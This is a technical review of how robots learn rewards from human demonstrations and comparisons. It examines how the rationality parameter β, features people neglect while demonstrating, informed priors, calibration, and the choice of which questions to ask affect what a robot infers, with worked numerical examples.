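A robot with a single β misses this ambiguity. It has already assumed that the person was careful, so it takes the variation as a sign of indifference. For example, suppose the cup can pass the laptop at 10, 20 or 30 cm. If the person wants distance, each extra 10 cm earns 1 unit of reward, and if they are indifferent it earns nothing. With β = 1, the probabilities of the three distances are

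- if the person wants distance: 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665
- if they are indifferent: 0.333 each

The person wants the cup kept away from the laptop but isn't paying attention to the laptop while demonstrating. Three of their ten demonstrations pass it at 10 cm, four at 20 cm and three at 30 cm. Multiplying the probabilities makes the hypothesis that the person is indifferent to distance 22 times as plausible as the true one, and ten more demonstrations with the same spread would make it about 480 times as plausible. If the robot used the correct β for the laptop, which is zero, it would give all three distances the same probability under both hypotheses, and the odds would stay even.

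The person's errors here are random, yet each batch of demonstrations leads the robot to assign more probability to the wrong reward. A Boltzmann model can account for random error only if β matches how much error there is. When β is too high for one feature, the model treats the person's carelessness about that feature as evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

### Detecting neglect from variance

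The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone keeping the cup upright will hold it at nearly the same angle every time, while a distance they aren't paying attention to will vary more. Research on human movement makes this plausible. *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (Kille, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026) cites a large body of work showing that people's movements vary little in directions that affect success and more in those that don't.

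Features that don't matter to the task also vary widely, so the robot first removes them. It gives a language model (GPT-5.2) a description of the task and the list of features, and asks whether a typical person would consider each one necessary. In the coffee scene, the laptop, the height above the table, the person sitting nearby and the tilt of the cup are relevant, and the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are distractors. Removing the distractors also saves computation, because any subset of the features could be the neglected ones, and eight features have 256 subsets while four have 16.

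The robot then computes the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations. The variance alone doesn't show whether the person attended to a feature, because features have different units and some vary more than others no matter how careful the person is. So the researchers simulated demonstrators in advance, one for each subset of features. Each attended closely to the features in its subset (β = 80) and ignored the rest (β = 0). The researchers repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each simulated person and computed the variances. This gave them two reference distributions of variance for every feature, one for when the person attends to it and one for when they don't.

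Finally, the robot uses Bayes' rule to compare the subsets. For each subset, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances, using the "ignored" distribution for features in the subset and the "attended" distribution for the others. It then treats the features in the most probable subset as the neglected ones.

With made-up numbers, suppose the distance to the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 3 cm when people attend to it and 6 cm when they don't. The sample variances followed roughly a chi-squared distribution in the simulations. For ten demonstrations with an observed standard deviation of s cm, this gives

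odds of neglect = (3/6)⁹ × exp[(9s²/2) × (1/3² − 1/6²)]

The odds are 23 to 1 in favour of neglect at s = 5 cm but 1.3 to 1 against it at s = 4 cm, so a one-centimetre difference in s can determine whether the robot relies on the demonstrations for information about the laptop.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* also acknowledges two simplifications in its method. The method treats the variances of different features as independent, although on a small table a path that avoids the laptop may have to pass closer to the person. It also treats attention as all or nothing for a whole session, although real attention can change within a single movement. Kille and colleagues point out that a sideways deviation in the middle of a reaching movement is harmless, while the same deviation near the target spoils the result. Similarly, someone might be careful about the laptop only while the cup is passing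 it, and a feature that adds up distances over the whole path could hide that care.

### Asking for another demonstration

High variance alone doesn't show whether the person was inattentive or indifferent. In the first method, the robot therefore says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on that distance. If the person cares about the laptop, the new demonstrations should show it.

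The robot treats the new demonstrations separately from the old ones. For the original set, it assigns a low β to the laptop and a high β to everything else, and for the new set it does the reverse. Each set then affects only the weights the person was presumably thinking about when they gave it.

In simulation, the arm started with ten demonstrations and received up to five more. It learned faster than two versions that asked about randomly chosen features, both when the demonstrations neglected one feature and when they neglected two. Adding the four distractors didn't change this. Neglecting a feature did not always do harm. When the simulated person ignored the height above the table, the learned behaviour was good from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also happened to stay low.

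Next, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand, giving three demonstrations for each task. Beforehand, they received a request with no details, watched the robot's current attempt, or heard an explanation naming the neglected feature. The robot learned from these demonstrations and a fixed initial set. Its score was the average true reward of the motions it ranked highest, scaled by the range of available rewards.

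| What participants received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A request with no details | −0.018 |
| The robot's current attempt | −0.016 |
| An explanation, with separate β values for the new demonstrations | +0.021 |
| An explanation, without separate β values | −0.017 |

Extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse unless the robot knew which feature they were about and weighted them accordingly. The explanation alone didn't help. When the researchers applied the separate weights to all three types of request, their results no longer differed significantly.

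The explanation is still useful because it justifies the weights. According to the published version of *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 tasks after an explanation, and in about half of those they emphasised only that feature. After watching the robot's attempt, they emphasised the right feature in only 15 of 24 tasks. When given no details, they emphasised it in 20 of 24, but always along with other features.

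### A prior that keeps only part of the demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already struggled to give them. In the October method, the robot instead uses the same diagnosis to rebuild its starting belief, which Merker and colleagues call an informed prior, and then asks comparison questions.

The robot first summarises the demonstration prior as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread for the weights. It then treats three groups of features differently:

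- For features that the demonstrations showed well, it keeps the belief it learned.
- For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations implied and spreads its belief across the values the weight could take.
- For irrelevant features, it holds the weight close to zero.

The informed prior removes the false inference about the laptop without weakening the correct inference about keeping the cup upright, whereas lowering β for all the demonstrations would weaken the correct one too.

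The robot's belief about the laptop affects which questions look informative. In the example with ten demonstrations, the robot ended up with odds of 22 to 1 that the laptop doesn't matter. Suppose a question shows two runs that differ only in their distance from the laptop. Someone who wants distance picks the farther run with probability 0.9, and someone who is indifferent picks either with probability 0.5. The information gain is 0.022 bits at those odds, but 0.147 bits, almost seven times as much, if the robot considers the two candidates equally likely. A question about the finer balance between height and tilt that is worth 0.05 bits would therefore rank above the laptop question at 22 to 1 and below it at even odds.

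The irrelevant features need separate treatment because the robot tends to ask about features it is very uncertain about. If it also flattened its belief about the apple, questions about the apple would look just as informative as questions about the laptop. Keeping the belief it learned from the demonstrations isn't safe either, because if the apple happened to lie beside the best route, the robot may have learned that people like to pass close to apples.

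To decide how firmly to hold an irrelevant weight at zero, the robot asks the language model about each feature ten times. If most answers say the feature is irrelevant, the precision of the belief (one divided by its variance) is

λ = c × τ

where c is the share of answers that said "irrelevant" and τ is the median precision for the well-shown features. Suppose the robot typically knows a well-shown weight to within 0.1, so τ = 100. With six "irrelevant" answers out of ten, λ = 60, and the belief makes a weight of 0 about 1,800 times as plausible as a weight of 0.5. That is very confident for a vote of six to four. If the bowl is a family heirloom and the person does want the cup kept away from it, the robot again starts out confident and wrong, this time because of the language model.

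### Better questions or a better starting belief?

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in two simulated scenes, the coffee table and one in which an arm carried a sharp utensil past a person and a stove. Each scene had four relevant features, and the ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of them. This made 20 configurations, each run with five random seeds. They mainly compared the informed prior with the standard method, which leaves the demonstration prior unchanged.

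On average, the informed prior scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five queries and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages matter more than this gain, which is the largest across many configurations and query counts.

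The gain could have come from asking about the right features or from starting with a better prior over their weights. The Targeted baseline helps separate these explanations. It keeps the original demonstration prior but chooses the queries expected to give the most information about the neglected weights. Learning with the informed prior still recovered the true reward faster, so choosing queries well does not make up for a bad prior.

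Each time the person picks the run that stays farther from the laptop, the odds that they want the cup kept away from it rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the odds start at 22 to 1 against, the robot needs six of these answers in a row before it considers this preference more likely than not. If they start even, it needs one. A robot with ten questions and two neglected features could use all ten just to correct what it inferred from the demonstrations.

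Two other baselines support this result. One corrected only the irrelevant weights, not the neglected ones. It did better than the standard method but worse than the full informed prior. Merker and colleagues conclude from this that much of the gain comes from removing the misleading signal about neglected features. The other baseline only replaced the demonstration prior with its Gaussian summary, and it did worse than the standard method because the summary loses some detail. The informed prior starts from the same summary, so its corrections more than make up for that loss.

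In a test on a physical arm, the arm carried a knife through a kitchen, and the true reward was for staying away from a stove and a cat and not pointing the blade at the cat. Each method learned in simulation, with ten questions, and the arm then performed the motions ranked highest under that method. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm carried the knife much closer to it under the standard method than with the informed prior, even after the ten questions. The same happened with the stove. Picking the questions at random left a similar gap, so the choice of questions was not the only problem.

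When the demonstrations neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar motions. The available motions varied widely in where the knife pointed, so many possible comparisons were informative about its direction. Few of the motions stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

The informed prior depends on correctly identifying which features the demonstrations neglected. If the robot mistakes a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, it discards what it learned about that feature and resets the feature's average weight to zero. In the simulations, such mistakes created a gap before the first query between results using the predicted diagnosis and those using the true list of neglected features. The gap was large enough to appear in the average results for the coffee scene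 with one neglected feature.

The robot can recover from this mistake fairly easily, because a flat belief about the feature makes questions about it look informative, and the answers then replace the information the robot discarded. The robot does not update its diagnosis as answers arrive, though Merker and colleagues suggest this as an extension.

The opposite mistake, treating a neglected feature as well demonstrated, is harder to correct. The robot remains confident that the feature doesn't matter, so it assigns almost no value to questions about it. It then does no better on that feature than under the standard method, and may do worse, because it is now less certain about other features and will ask about those first.

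### Twelve people and ten questions

The October study also had 12 participants, who answered comparison queries about the coffee scene on a screen. Each participant tried both the standard and the informed prior, each with and without an explanation. In the conditions with an explanation, participants learned which feature the robot was uncertain about and were asked to focus on it. In every condition, they answered ten queries in each of two tasks. The robot had been poorly taught about the laptop in one task and about the person in the other.

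Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < 0.001 for each). Each alone helped about equally, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale of 100. The informed prior did not affect workload, which makes sense because participants couldn't see it.

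Participants didn't clearly prefer any condition. One participant found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about, while another didn't know how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

Participants who answered queries rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a different group who had given demonstrations by guiding an arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups.

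The study gives good evidence that a correct diagnosis helps, but the robot didn't have to make the diagnosis itself. In every condition, it received the true list of well-shown, neglected and irrelevant features. The demonstrations came from a simulated demonstrator that behaved randomly on the neglected feature, rather than from participants, and the robot started with the same belief for everyone. In the earlier study, too, the explanation always named the right feature. So neither study tested whether variance reveals what a real person has neglected.

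The experimenters also told participants the four goals of the task, showed them examples of good behaviour and scored the robot against weights the experimenters had chosen. This made the results comparable between participants, but it leaves open how the method would work for people who have their own priorities and haven't just been given a list of goals.

### Why explanations stop helping

In the simulations, explanations helped at first when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, but the score peaked after a few queries and began to fall. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference. When explanations were combined with the standard prior, the score leveled off below that of the standard method without explanations in both scenes, whether the demonstrations had neglected one feature or two.

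This happens because the simulated person follows the explanation completely. When asked to focus on the laptop, they ignore the cup's tilt, its height and the person nearby, and the robot's model of the answer also leaves out those features. The answers show that distance from the laptop is good, but not how much tilt the person would accept to keep the cup another 5 cm away.

The limit on the length of the weight vector then makes matters worse. Suppose the person cares equally about all four features, so each true weight is 0.5. If the answers raise the laptop's weight to 0.9, the squares of the other three can sum to at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which leaves about 0.25 for each. The robot now gives the laptop 3.6 times as much weight as spilling the coffee, although none of the answers gave any information about coffee.

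The standard prior has another drawback. The person ignores the irrelevant features when answering, so their answers can't directly correct any false lessons about apples or forks. The informed prior has already removed most of those lessons.

Explanations appear to help more in the human study, where adding them to the standard prior clearly improved the result after ten queries (p = 0.001). This may be because simulated people without an explanation weigh every feature consistently, apart from random noise, whereas real people probably look at only one or two. Real people may also keep paying attention to the coffee when asked to focus on the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot's uncertainty about the neglected feature falls, but they have not tested when to widen it or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

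### Errors that look like care

The main weakness of the approach, as with the stiff wrist, is that a consistent error has low variance and so looks like care. Suppose the person always carries the cup past the laptop at a distance of about 10 cm, varying by only 1 cm. Under the made-up reference distributions used earlier, the odds are about 350 to 1 that the person was attending to the laptop. The robot therefore treats the distance as well taught and keeps what it learned from it.

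The robot learns a badly wrong preference. If all ten demonstrations pass the laptop at 10 cm, indifference to the laptop is about 480,000 times as plausible as the true preference, compared with 22 times when the distances varied. Yet the detector flags only the demonstrations with varied distances, which are less misleading. In the corridor, it would likewise have classified the distance to people as well taught.

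The same assumption appears elsewhere in robotics, sometimes with better justification. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a robot performs a task by learning which positions and angles it has to control precisely. The method counts a direction as constrained if successful demonstrations vary little along it, and it identified the constraints with 94 per cent accuracy from 30 demonstrations per task. But a scripted planner produced those demonstrations in simulation, and the researchers varied the motions wherever precision didn't matter. Under these conditions, low variance is a reliable sign of a requirement. It is not a reliable sign when a person repeats a motion out of habit or because the arm they are moving is stiff.

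Equipment can also lower the variance. Kille and colleagues tested a controller that physically assists people as they move, and in one mode it reduces variation even in directions that don't affect the task. A robot that learned from demonstrations given with this kind of assistance could wrongly attribute the reduced variation to the person's care.

Attention can even increase variance. In the May study, after an explanation, the standard deviation between participants in the distance they kept from the named object rose from 0.022 to 0.099 on the feature's scale for the person at the table, and from 0.062 to 0.137 for the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* attributes this to an ambiguous instruction. Some participants showed a safe working distance, while others moved the cup as far away as they could. Both groups were paying attention to the object, but a designer who pooled their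 demonstrations and ran the detector might conclude that they were ignoring it.

The simulations don't test repeated errors, because the simulated people always neglected a feature by behaving randomly on it. If the demonstrations neglected one feature at random and got another consistently wrong, the informed prior would widen the robot's belief about the neglected feature and leave it confident about the wrong one. In the laptop example, a question about a randomly neglected distance is worth 0.147 bits, while a question about a distance that was wrong in all ten demonstrations is worth about a millionth of a bit. The standard method would already rarely ask about the consistently wrong distance, and the informed prior makes that question even less likely by raising the value of asking about the neglected one.

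## Measuring how far to trust demonstrations in grid worlds and with people

The variance of the demonstrations can't reveal a consistent error, but a robot can detect one if it already knows what the person is trying to do. Suppose the driver who habitually follows one second behind the car in front agrees to practise with a reward that is highest at two seconds, and out of habit still keeps to one. If the robot considers gaps of one, two and three seconds, the Boltzmann model gives each stretch of this driving a probability of

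e^(−β) / (1 + 2e^(−β))

This is 0.21 at β = 1 and 0.33 at β = 0. The best-fitting β is zero, and a robot that uses it will learn nothing from this person's demonstrations. Without the practice drive, the robot would have given odds of 460 to 1 in favor of the wrong reward after five stretches.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring β this way improves what the robot learns. Earlier researchers usually left β at 1 or picked a value by hand, often the same one for every kind of feedback.

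### Calibrating β on a known reward

The experiments used grids of 10 by 10 coloured squares with a goal in one corner. A reward gives each of four colours a value, and the robot considers 1,000 candidate rewards. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses where it should end. The model treats a demonstration as a series of choices between single moves and keeps the normaliser.

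In the calibration phase, the person gives five pieces of feedback based on each of four randomly chosen rewards that the robot also knows. For each kind of feedback, the robot picks the β that makes that feedback most probable. It then infers an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues compared this fitted β with a default of 1 and with an oracle that used the true β. They measured regret on a scale from 0, where the robot does as well as it would if given the true reward, to 1, where it does no better than moving at random.

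Calibration recovered β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06 for each kind of feedback, and the fitted robot did about as well as the oracle. The default robot did much worse when the simulated people were far less reliable than it assumed, but its regret was about the same as the oracle's when they were more reliable.

### Why it is safer to set β too low

The paper offers three propositions to explain this asymmetry. The first is that if the person always picks the best option, the true reward is a best fit at any β. In the proof, the person's choice has the highest score under the true reward, and multiplying every score by β doesn't change which is highest. According to the proof, it follows that the true reward makes the choice as probable as any reward can.

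That last step leaves out the normaliser, and the proposition fails when it is included. Suppose the true values are 0.8 for red and 0.6 for blue, and the person correctly picks a red square over a blue one. At β = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 0.55, while a rival reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue gives it 0.80. The rival fits the choice better at every positive β because the difference between its two values is larger.

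If a person picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n, whatever β is. No rival reward can give it a probability above 1, so one correct choice can shift the odds toward a rival by at most a factor of n.

The second proposition is that the robot grows more confident as β rises. At β = 0, every reward predicts the choice equally well, so the belief doesn't change. As β grows without limit, the probability of any reward under which the choice was not the best falls to zero, and the belief concentrates on the rest. The proof compares only these two extremes, and confidence can fall between them. For example, if two rewards both rank the chosen option first, one by a wide margin and the other narrowly, the choice supports the first more strongly at a moderate β but supports both about equally at a very high β.

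The third proposition covers mistakes. Suppose the person picks an option worth g less than the best one under the true reward. The denominator of the Boltzmann model includes the best option's term, so the probability of the choice is at most

exp(β × chosen score) / exp(β × best score) = exp(−βg)

This limit falls exponentially as β rises. A rival reward that ranks the mistaken choice first gives it a probability of at least 1/n, so the odds in the rival's favour are at least exp(βg)/n. With two options and a mistake that lowers the reward by 2 units, these minimum odds are 3.7 to 1 at β = 1, about 11,000 to 1 at β = 5 and 240 million to 1 at β = 10.

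So a correct choice can do only limited damage at any β, while the damage from a mistake grows without limit as β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to err on the low side. In their tests with simulated short-sighted people, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought the performance of the robot using it closer to that of the robot using a fitted β, and raising the default to 5 widened the gap.

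Newer evidence supports the same conclusion when demonstrations are few. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests with four simulated experts, from random to optimal, in which the learner was run with all four values of β on each expert. With little data, the learner did best when it was set to underestimate the expert, but matching the assumed β to the true one mattered more as data increased.

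However, underestimating β made the estimated values of the colours less accurate, even where the robot's behaviour was just as good. It can also lead the robot to request the wrong kind of feedback.

### Biased people, simulated and real

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who discount later rewards too heavily (myopia), people who attend mostly to the most intense moment of a path (extremal bias), and people who misjudge the chance of good outcomes (optimism or pessimism). No value of β describes these people exactly.

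Fitting β still reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, in the grids and in a small driving simulator. It didn't help with optimism. When simulated people had both myopia and extremal bias, the average regrets were 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an oracle given the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between the fitted β and the oracle could be due to chance.

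Fitting β fails for two reasons. Under strong optimism, no combination of reward and β predicted the behaviour well, and the best β varied so much between rewards that a value measured on one was a poor guide to another. Under extreme myopia, the Boltzmann model predicted the behaviour well and the best β was stable, but all the candidate rewards predicted the behaviour about equally well, so the robot couldn't tell them apart. A good fit in calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will find the right reward.

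The user study had seven participants, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen showed each reward as a value for each colour. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the grid advance six steps a second and the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw how many steps each path spent on each colour. To test each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four.

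| Feedback used | Fitted β compared with default | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | Better | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so β made little difference there. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values overstate the evidence if the tests treated every trial as independent. The study deliberately made one kind of feedback harder to give than the other, so it shows that calibration can detect a gap in difficulty but doesn't measure how large that gap is on a real robot.

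### Which kind of feedback to ask for

The benefit was largest when the robot could choose what to ask for. It chose by computing the expected information gain of every available request, and β affects both that calculation and the interpretation of the reply.

Ghosal and colleagues found that when a person is equally reliable at both, a demonstration gives more information than a comparison only if that reliability is high. At low β, comparisons gave more information, even though a demonstration is a choice from many more options.

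A simplified version of their explanation uses four candidate rewards: the person likes red, dislikes red, likes blue or dislikes blue. There are 24 routes. Each candidate has one matching route, which is worth 2 under that reward, −2 under its opposite and 0 under the two rewards about the other colour. The remaining 20 routes are worth 0 to everyone. In a demonstration the person picks any of the 24, and in a comparison they choose between the two red routes. The expected gains in bits are

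| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.50 |

An unreliable person usually demonstrates one of the 20 neutral routes, which carries no information. The comparison removes those routes, but it covers only red, so it yields at most half a bit on average here. As the person becomes more reliable, a demonstration soon yields more information than the comparison.

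The researchers tested whether β matters more for choosing requests or for interpreting replies by giving the robot the true values for one, both or neither. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. The β used for choosing mattered more, because once the robot knew to ask for comparisons, interpreting them with the default only made it trust the answers too little, which did little harm. In another test, the true β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations whether it chose with the true values or the default, so the harm came from reading too much into them.

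These results challenge the habit of starting with demonstrations, but they don't contradict the order theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, which is only about order and not about whether a demonstration is the best thing to request. The theorem holds even if demonstrations are nearly worthless, because having them first then hardly changes which questions the robot asks, and "at least as much information" allows a tie. In the grids, however, a demonstration uses up a request that could have gone to a comparison.

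Studies in which demonstrations worked best at first mostly assumed that people were reliable. The INQUIRE learner, for instance, used a β of 20 throughout. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* assumes a teacher who never errs, and under that assumption five demonstrations narrow down the reward more than five comparisons, corrections or stops.

The best request can also change during a session. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people get tired, which makes them less reliable and may make it worth switching to another format. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) considers the burden each format places on the person and how likely they are to reply in it, as well as how informative it is. Ghosal and colleagues left accounting for that burden to future work.

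### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Even with a fitted β, the robot's model of the person is imperfect. The harm this causes depends on the conditions of the two theorems in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

In the first, actions lie on a continuous scale and the robot picks the reward that best fits the observed ones. For any set of observed actions, there is an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, whose most likely actions are the observed ones, and whose true reward is nonetheless far from the inferred one. (The paper puts the squared error above half of the largest possible value. The argument supports a quarter, because an inferred value in the middle of a range is at most half the range from the truth.)

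The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. In the paper's example, actions run from 0 to 1 and the robot sees a single action at 1. It concludes that the person prefers high numbers, but the person actually prefers low numbers and is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, the person acts inside it only about once in a thousand tries, so the model is accurate on average, but the robot happened to see one of the exceptions. The paper calls this construction adversarial and considers it unlikely in practice.

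The second theorem has a short proof if there is enough data for chance to play no part. Let D be how much better, in average log-probability per action, a perfect description of the person would predict their behaviour than the robot's model does with the true reward. No reward can make the model beat a perfect description, so the best-fitting reward beats the true one by at most D. Now suppose the fit gets worse by at least (c/2)d² at a distance d from the best-fitting reward. Then (c/2)d² can't exceed D, which gives

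d² ≤ 2D / c

Halving the flaw in the model halves the limit on the squared error. This limit holds under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. The condition fails even in some simple cases. In a 3 by 3 grid in the paper, going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

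The guarantee also depends on the constant c, which in a Boltzmann choice between trajectories is at most β² times the variance of any one feature among the options. If the options hardly differ in their distance from the laptop, c is close to zero and the guarantee is nearly vacuous. Lowering β to suit an unreliable person reduces D, but it also reduces c, so the theorem doesn't show that calibration will help.

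The limits on D for specific biases can be very loose. Applied to the paper's grid (five actions, a goal reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), its limit for short-sightedness allows D to reach 1,200 for a person whose discount factor is 0.9. The reward parameter in that grid ranges only from 1 to 4, so its squared error can't exceed 9.

The experiments are more encouraging than the limits. In simulated grids and a lunar landing game, small flaws in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the model from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these players, the inferred position got steadily closer to the true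 one. This is good evidence that improving the model helps, though it covers only one parameter and averages over ten people.

### What calibration needs

To calibrate β, the robot must know the reward and the person must be willing to act on it. Behaviour alone reveals only the product of β and the reward, as with the neglected laptop. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake looks just like a careless one with a lot at stake.

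Fixing the length of the weight vector removes this ambiguity, and Ghosal and colleagues mention that a robot could then estimate β while the reward is still unknown. But the estimate wouldn't show that the driver's steady one-second gap is a habit. A very reliable person who wanted a one-second gap would drive the same way, so the estimated β would be high. *Robots That Know What to Ask* also relies on known rewards, because its separate high and low values of β were tuned on simulated feedback.

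The known reward used for practice must conflict with the driver's habit. If that reward happens to be highest at the driver's habitual one second, the driver looks perfect and the fitted β rises without limit. Using several different rewards makes such a coincidence less likely, but it takes time. In the simulations, people gave 20 pieces of calibration feedback of each kind so that the robot could interpret five pieces of feedback about the actual task.

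The measured β must also carry over to the real task. In the user study, every reward was a list of numbers on a screen, so the results show transfer only from one stated reward to another in the same grid. People acting on their own preferences may be more or less careful. They may also drop a habit when an instruction draws attention to it, then return to it afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting someone to adopt a reward may be difficult, and cite earlier work in a driving simulator where a similar calibration succeeded.

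### What one β cannot repair

Lowering β reduces the weight of a misleading demonstration but never makes it favour the true reward. With the stiff wrist and four possible routes, each demonstration favours the wrong reward by e^β:1. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the odds for the wrong reward after five demonstrations from 148:1 to 1.6:1, which comparisons can easily overcome. However, it also reduces the weight of what the person demonstrated well.

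Using a separate β for each feature, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* does, avoids some of that loss. β can also vary from one answer to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes this approach with language models trained on people's comparisons of their outputs, giving less weight to comparisons where bias is expected to make the answer unreliable. This requires knowing in advance which comparisons the bias will affect.

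Changing β also cannot add a feature that the robot lacks. In the test where Mehta and Losey removed a feature from DemPref, a different β would at most have changed how fast the behaviour got worse.

### Can other feedback outvote a demonstration?

If the robot trusts a demonstration too much, plenty of other feedback might still correct it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAVRL* with a method that learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. In three small grids, the learner received simulated feedback consisting of one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 observations of whether and when a person stopped the agent.

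They then made one kind of feedback much noisier than the learner assumed. The true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, where the learner assumed 10, and 0.01 for comparisons, where it assumed 5. The scores below are averages over ten runs, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for near-optimal behaviour.

| Feedback made unreliable | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
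| Comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| All four | 43 | 50 | 54 |

One overrated demonstration did more damage than 64 overrated comparisons, and in the first two grids it did about as much as corrupting all the feedback. The other feedback did help, since the scores in those two grids were 15 and 10 with the bad demonstration alone. The standard errors reach 17 points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between demonstrations and other feedback is large.

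Baur and colleagues present it as an advantage that the model of the person determines the relative weight of each kind of feedback, so nobody has to set it. The results show that this is risky, because the assumed β then acts as the weight. A demonstration contains many moves, and at β = 10 the learner treats each of them as nearly deliberate, so other feedback can't easily outweigh the demonstration if β is wrong. The error here was random, and the learner didn't choose its own questions, so a consistent error combined with active questioning could be worse.

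An earlier study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), found demonstrations less fragile. It simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. In two of them, both simulated walking or running tasks, noise reduced the match between learned and true rewards less for demonstrations than for ratings and comparisons, although the match for demonstrations was poorer to begin with.

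The difference probably comes from what the learner compares a demonstration with. Metz and colleagues trained the learner to prefer each demonstration to random behaviour, and a slightly clumsy expert still does better than random. Baur and colleagues compared each move with every other possible move, so any slip counted as a deliberate choice. Mistakes do less harm when demonstrations are compared with random behaviour, for the same reason that it helps to assume a smaller choice set for someone using a clumsy joystick.

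Metz and colleagues also averaged the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback. The average matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than a typical one in a walking task. Weighting each reward by the learner's certainty didn't reliably fix this, and they suggest the certainty estimates may be poorly calibrated.

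## When choosing questions by a wrong model is worse than choosing at random

A robot chooses its own questions to learn faster than it would from random ones. If its model of the person is wrong, it can end up worse off than with random questions, however many answers it collects. Statisticians call this error active learning bias. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that learners that choose questions by information gain can suffer from it.

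### A straight line through a curve

The first illustration uses data that follow the curve y = x². One learner fits a curve of the right shape, and another fits a straight line through the origin. The curve-fitting learner recovers the whole curve even from points bunched in one part of the range. The straight-line learner does much worse with bunched points than with evenly spread ones.

A small calculation shows how choosing questions causes the bunching. Suppose y = x², but the learner fits a straight line through the origin. It can measure y at any whole number x from 1 to 10, and takes enough measurements for the noise to average out. If it spreads them evenly, the best-fitting line has a slope of 7.9 and an average squared error of 157 across the ten values. If it instead chooses measurements to maximise information gain, it measures only at x = 10, where the slope has the largest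 effect on y. It finds y = 100 and settles on a slope of 10, which has an average squared error of 333. Its predictions are correct only at x = 10, and more measurements there make it more confident in that slope.

Sloman and colleagues define the bias as the proportion by which the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best model available to it. Here, with squared error as the loss, the bias is 113 per cent.

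They then simulated learners that made 100 measurements of a noisy quadratic curve, with 1,000 runs for each kind of learner. Learners that fitted a quadratic or cubic curve did well sooner when they chose measurements by information gain than when they chose at random. Learners that fitted a straight line ended up worse with information gain, and their bias was larger the further the truth was from a straight line. In this kind of regression, the most informative measurement points depend on the model and not on the results, so the larger bias came from the same lopsided choice of points.

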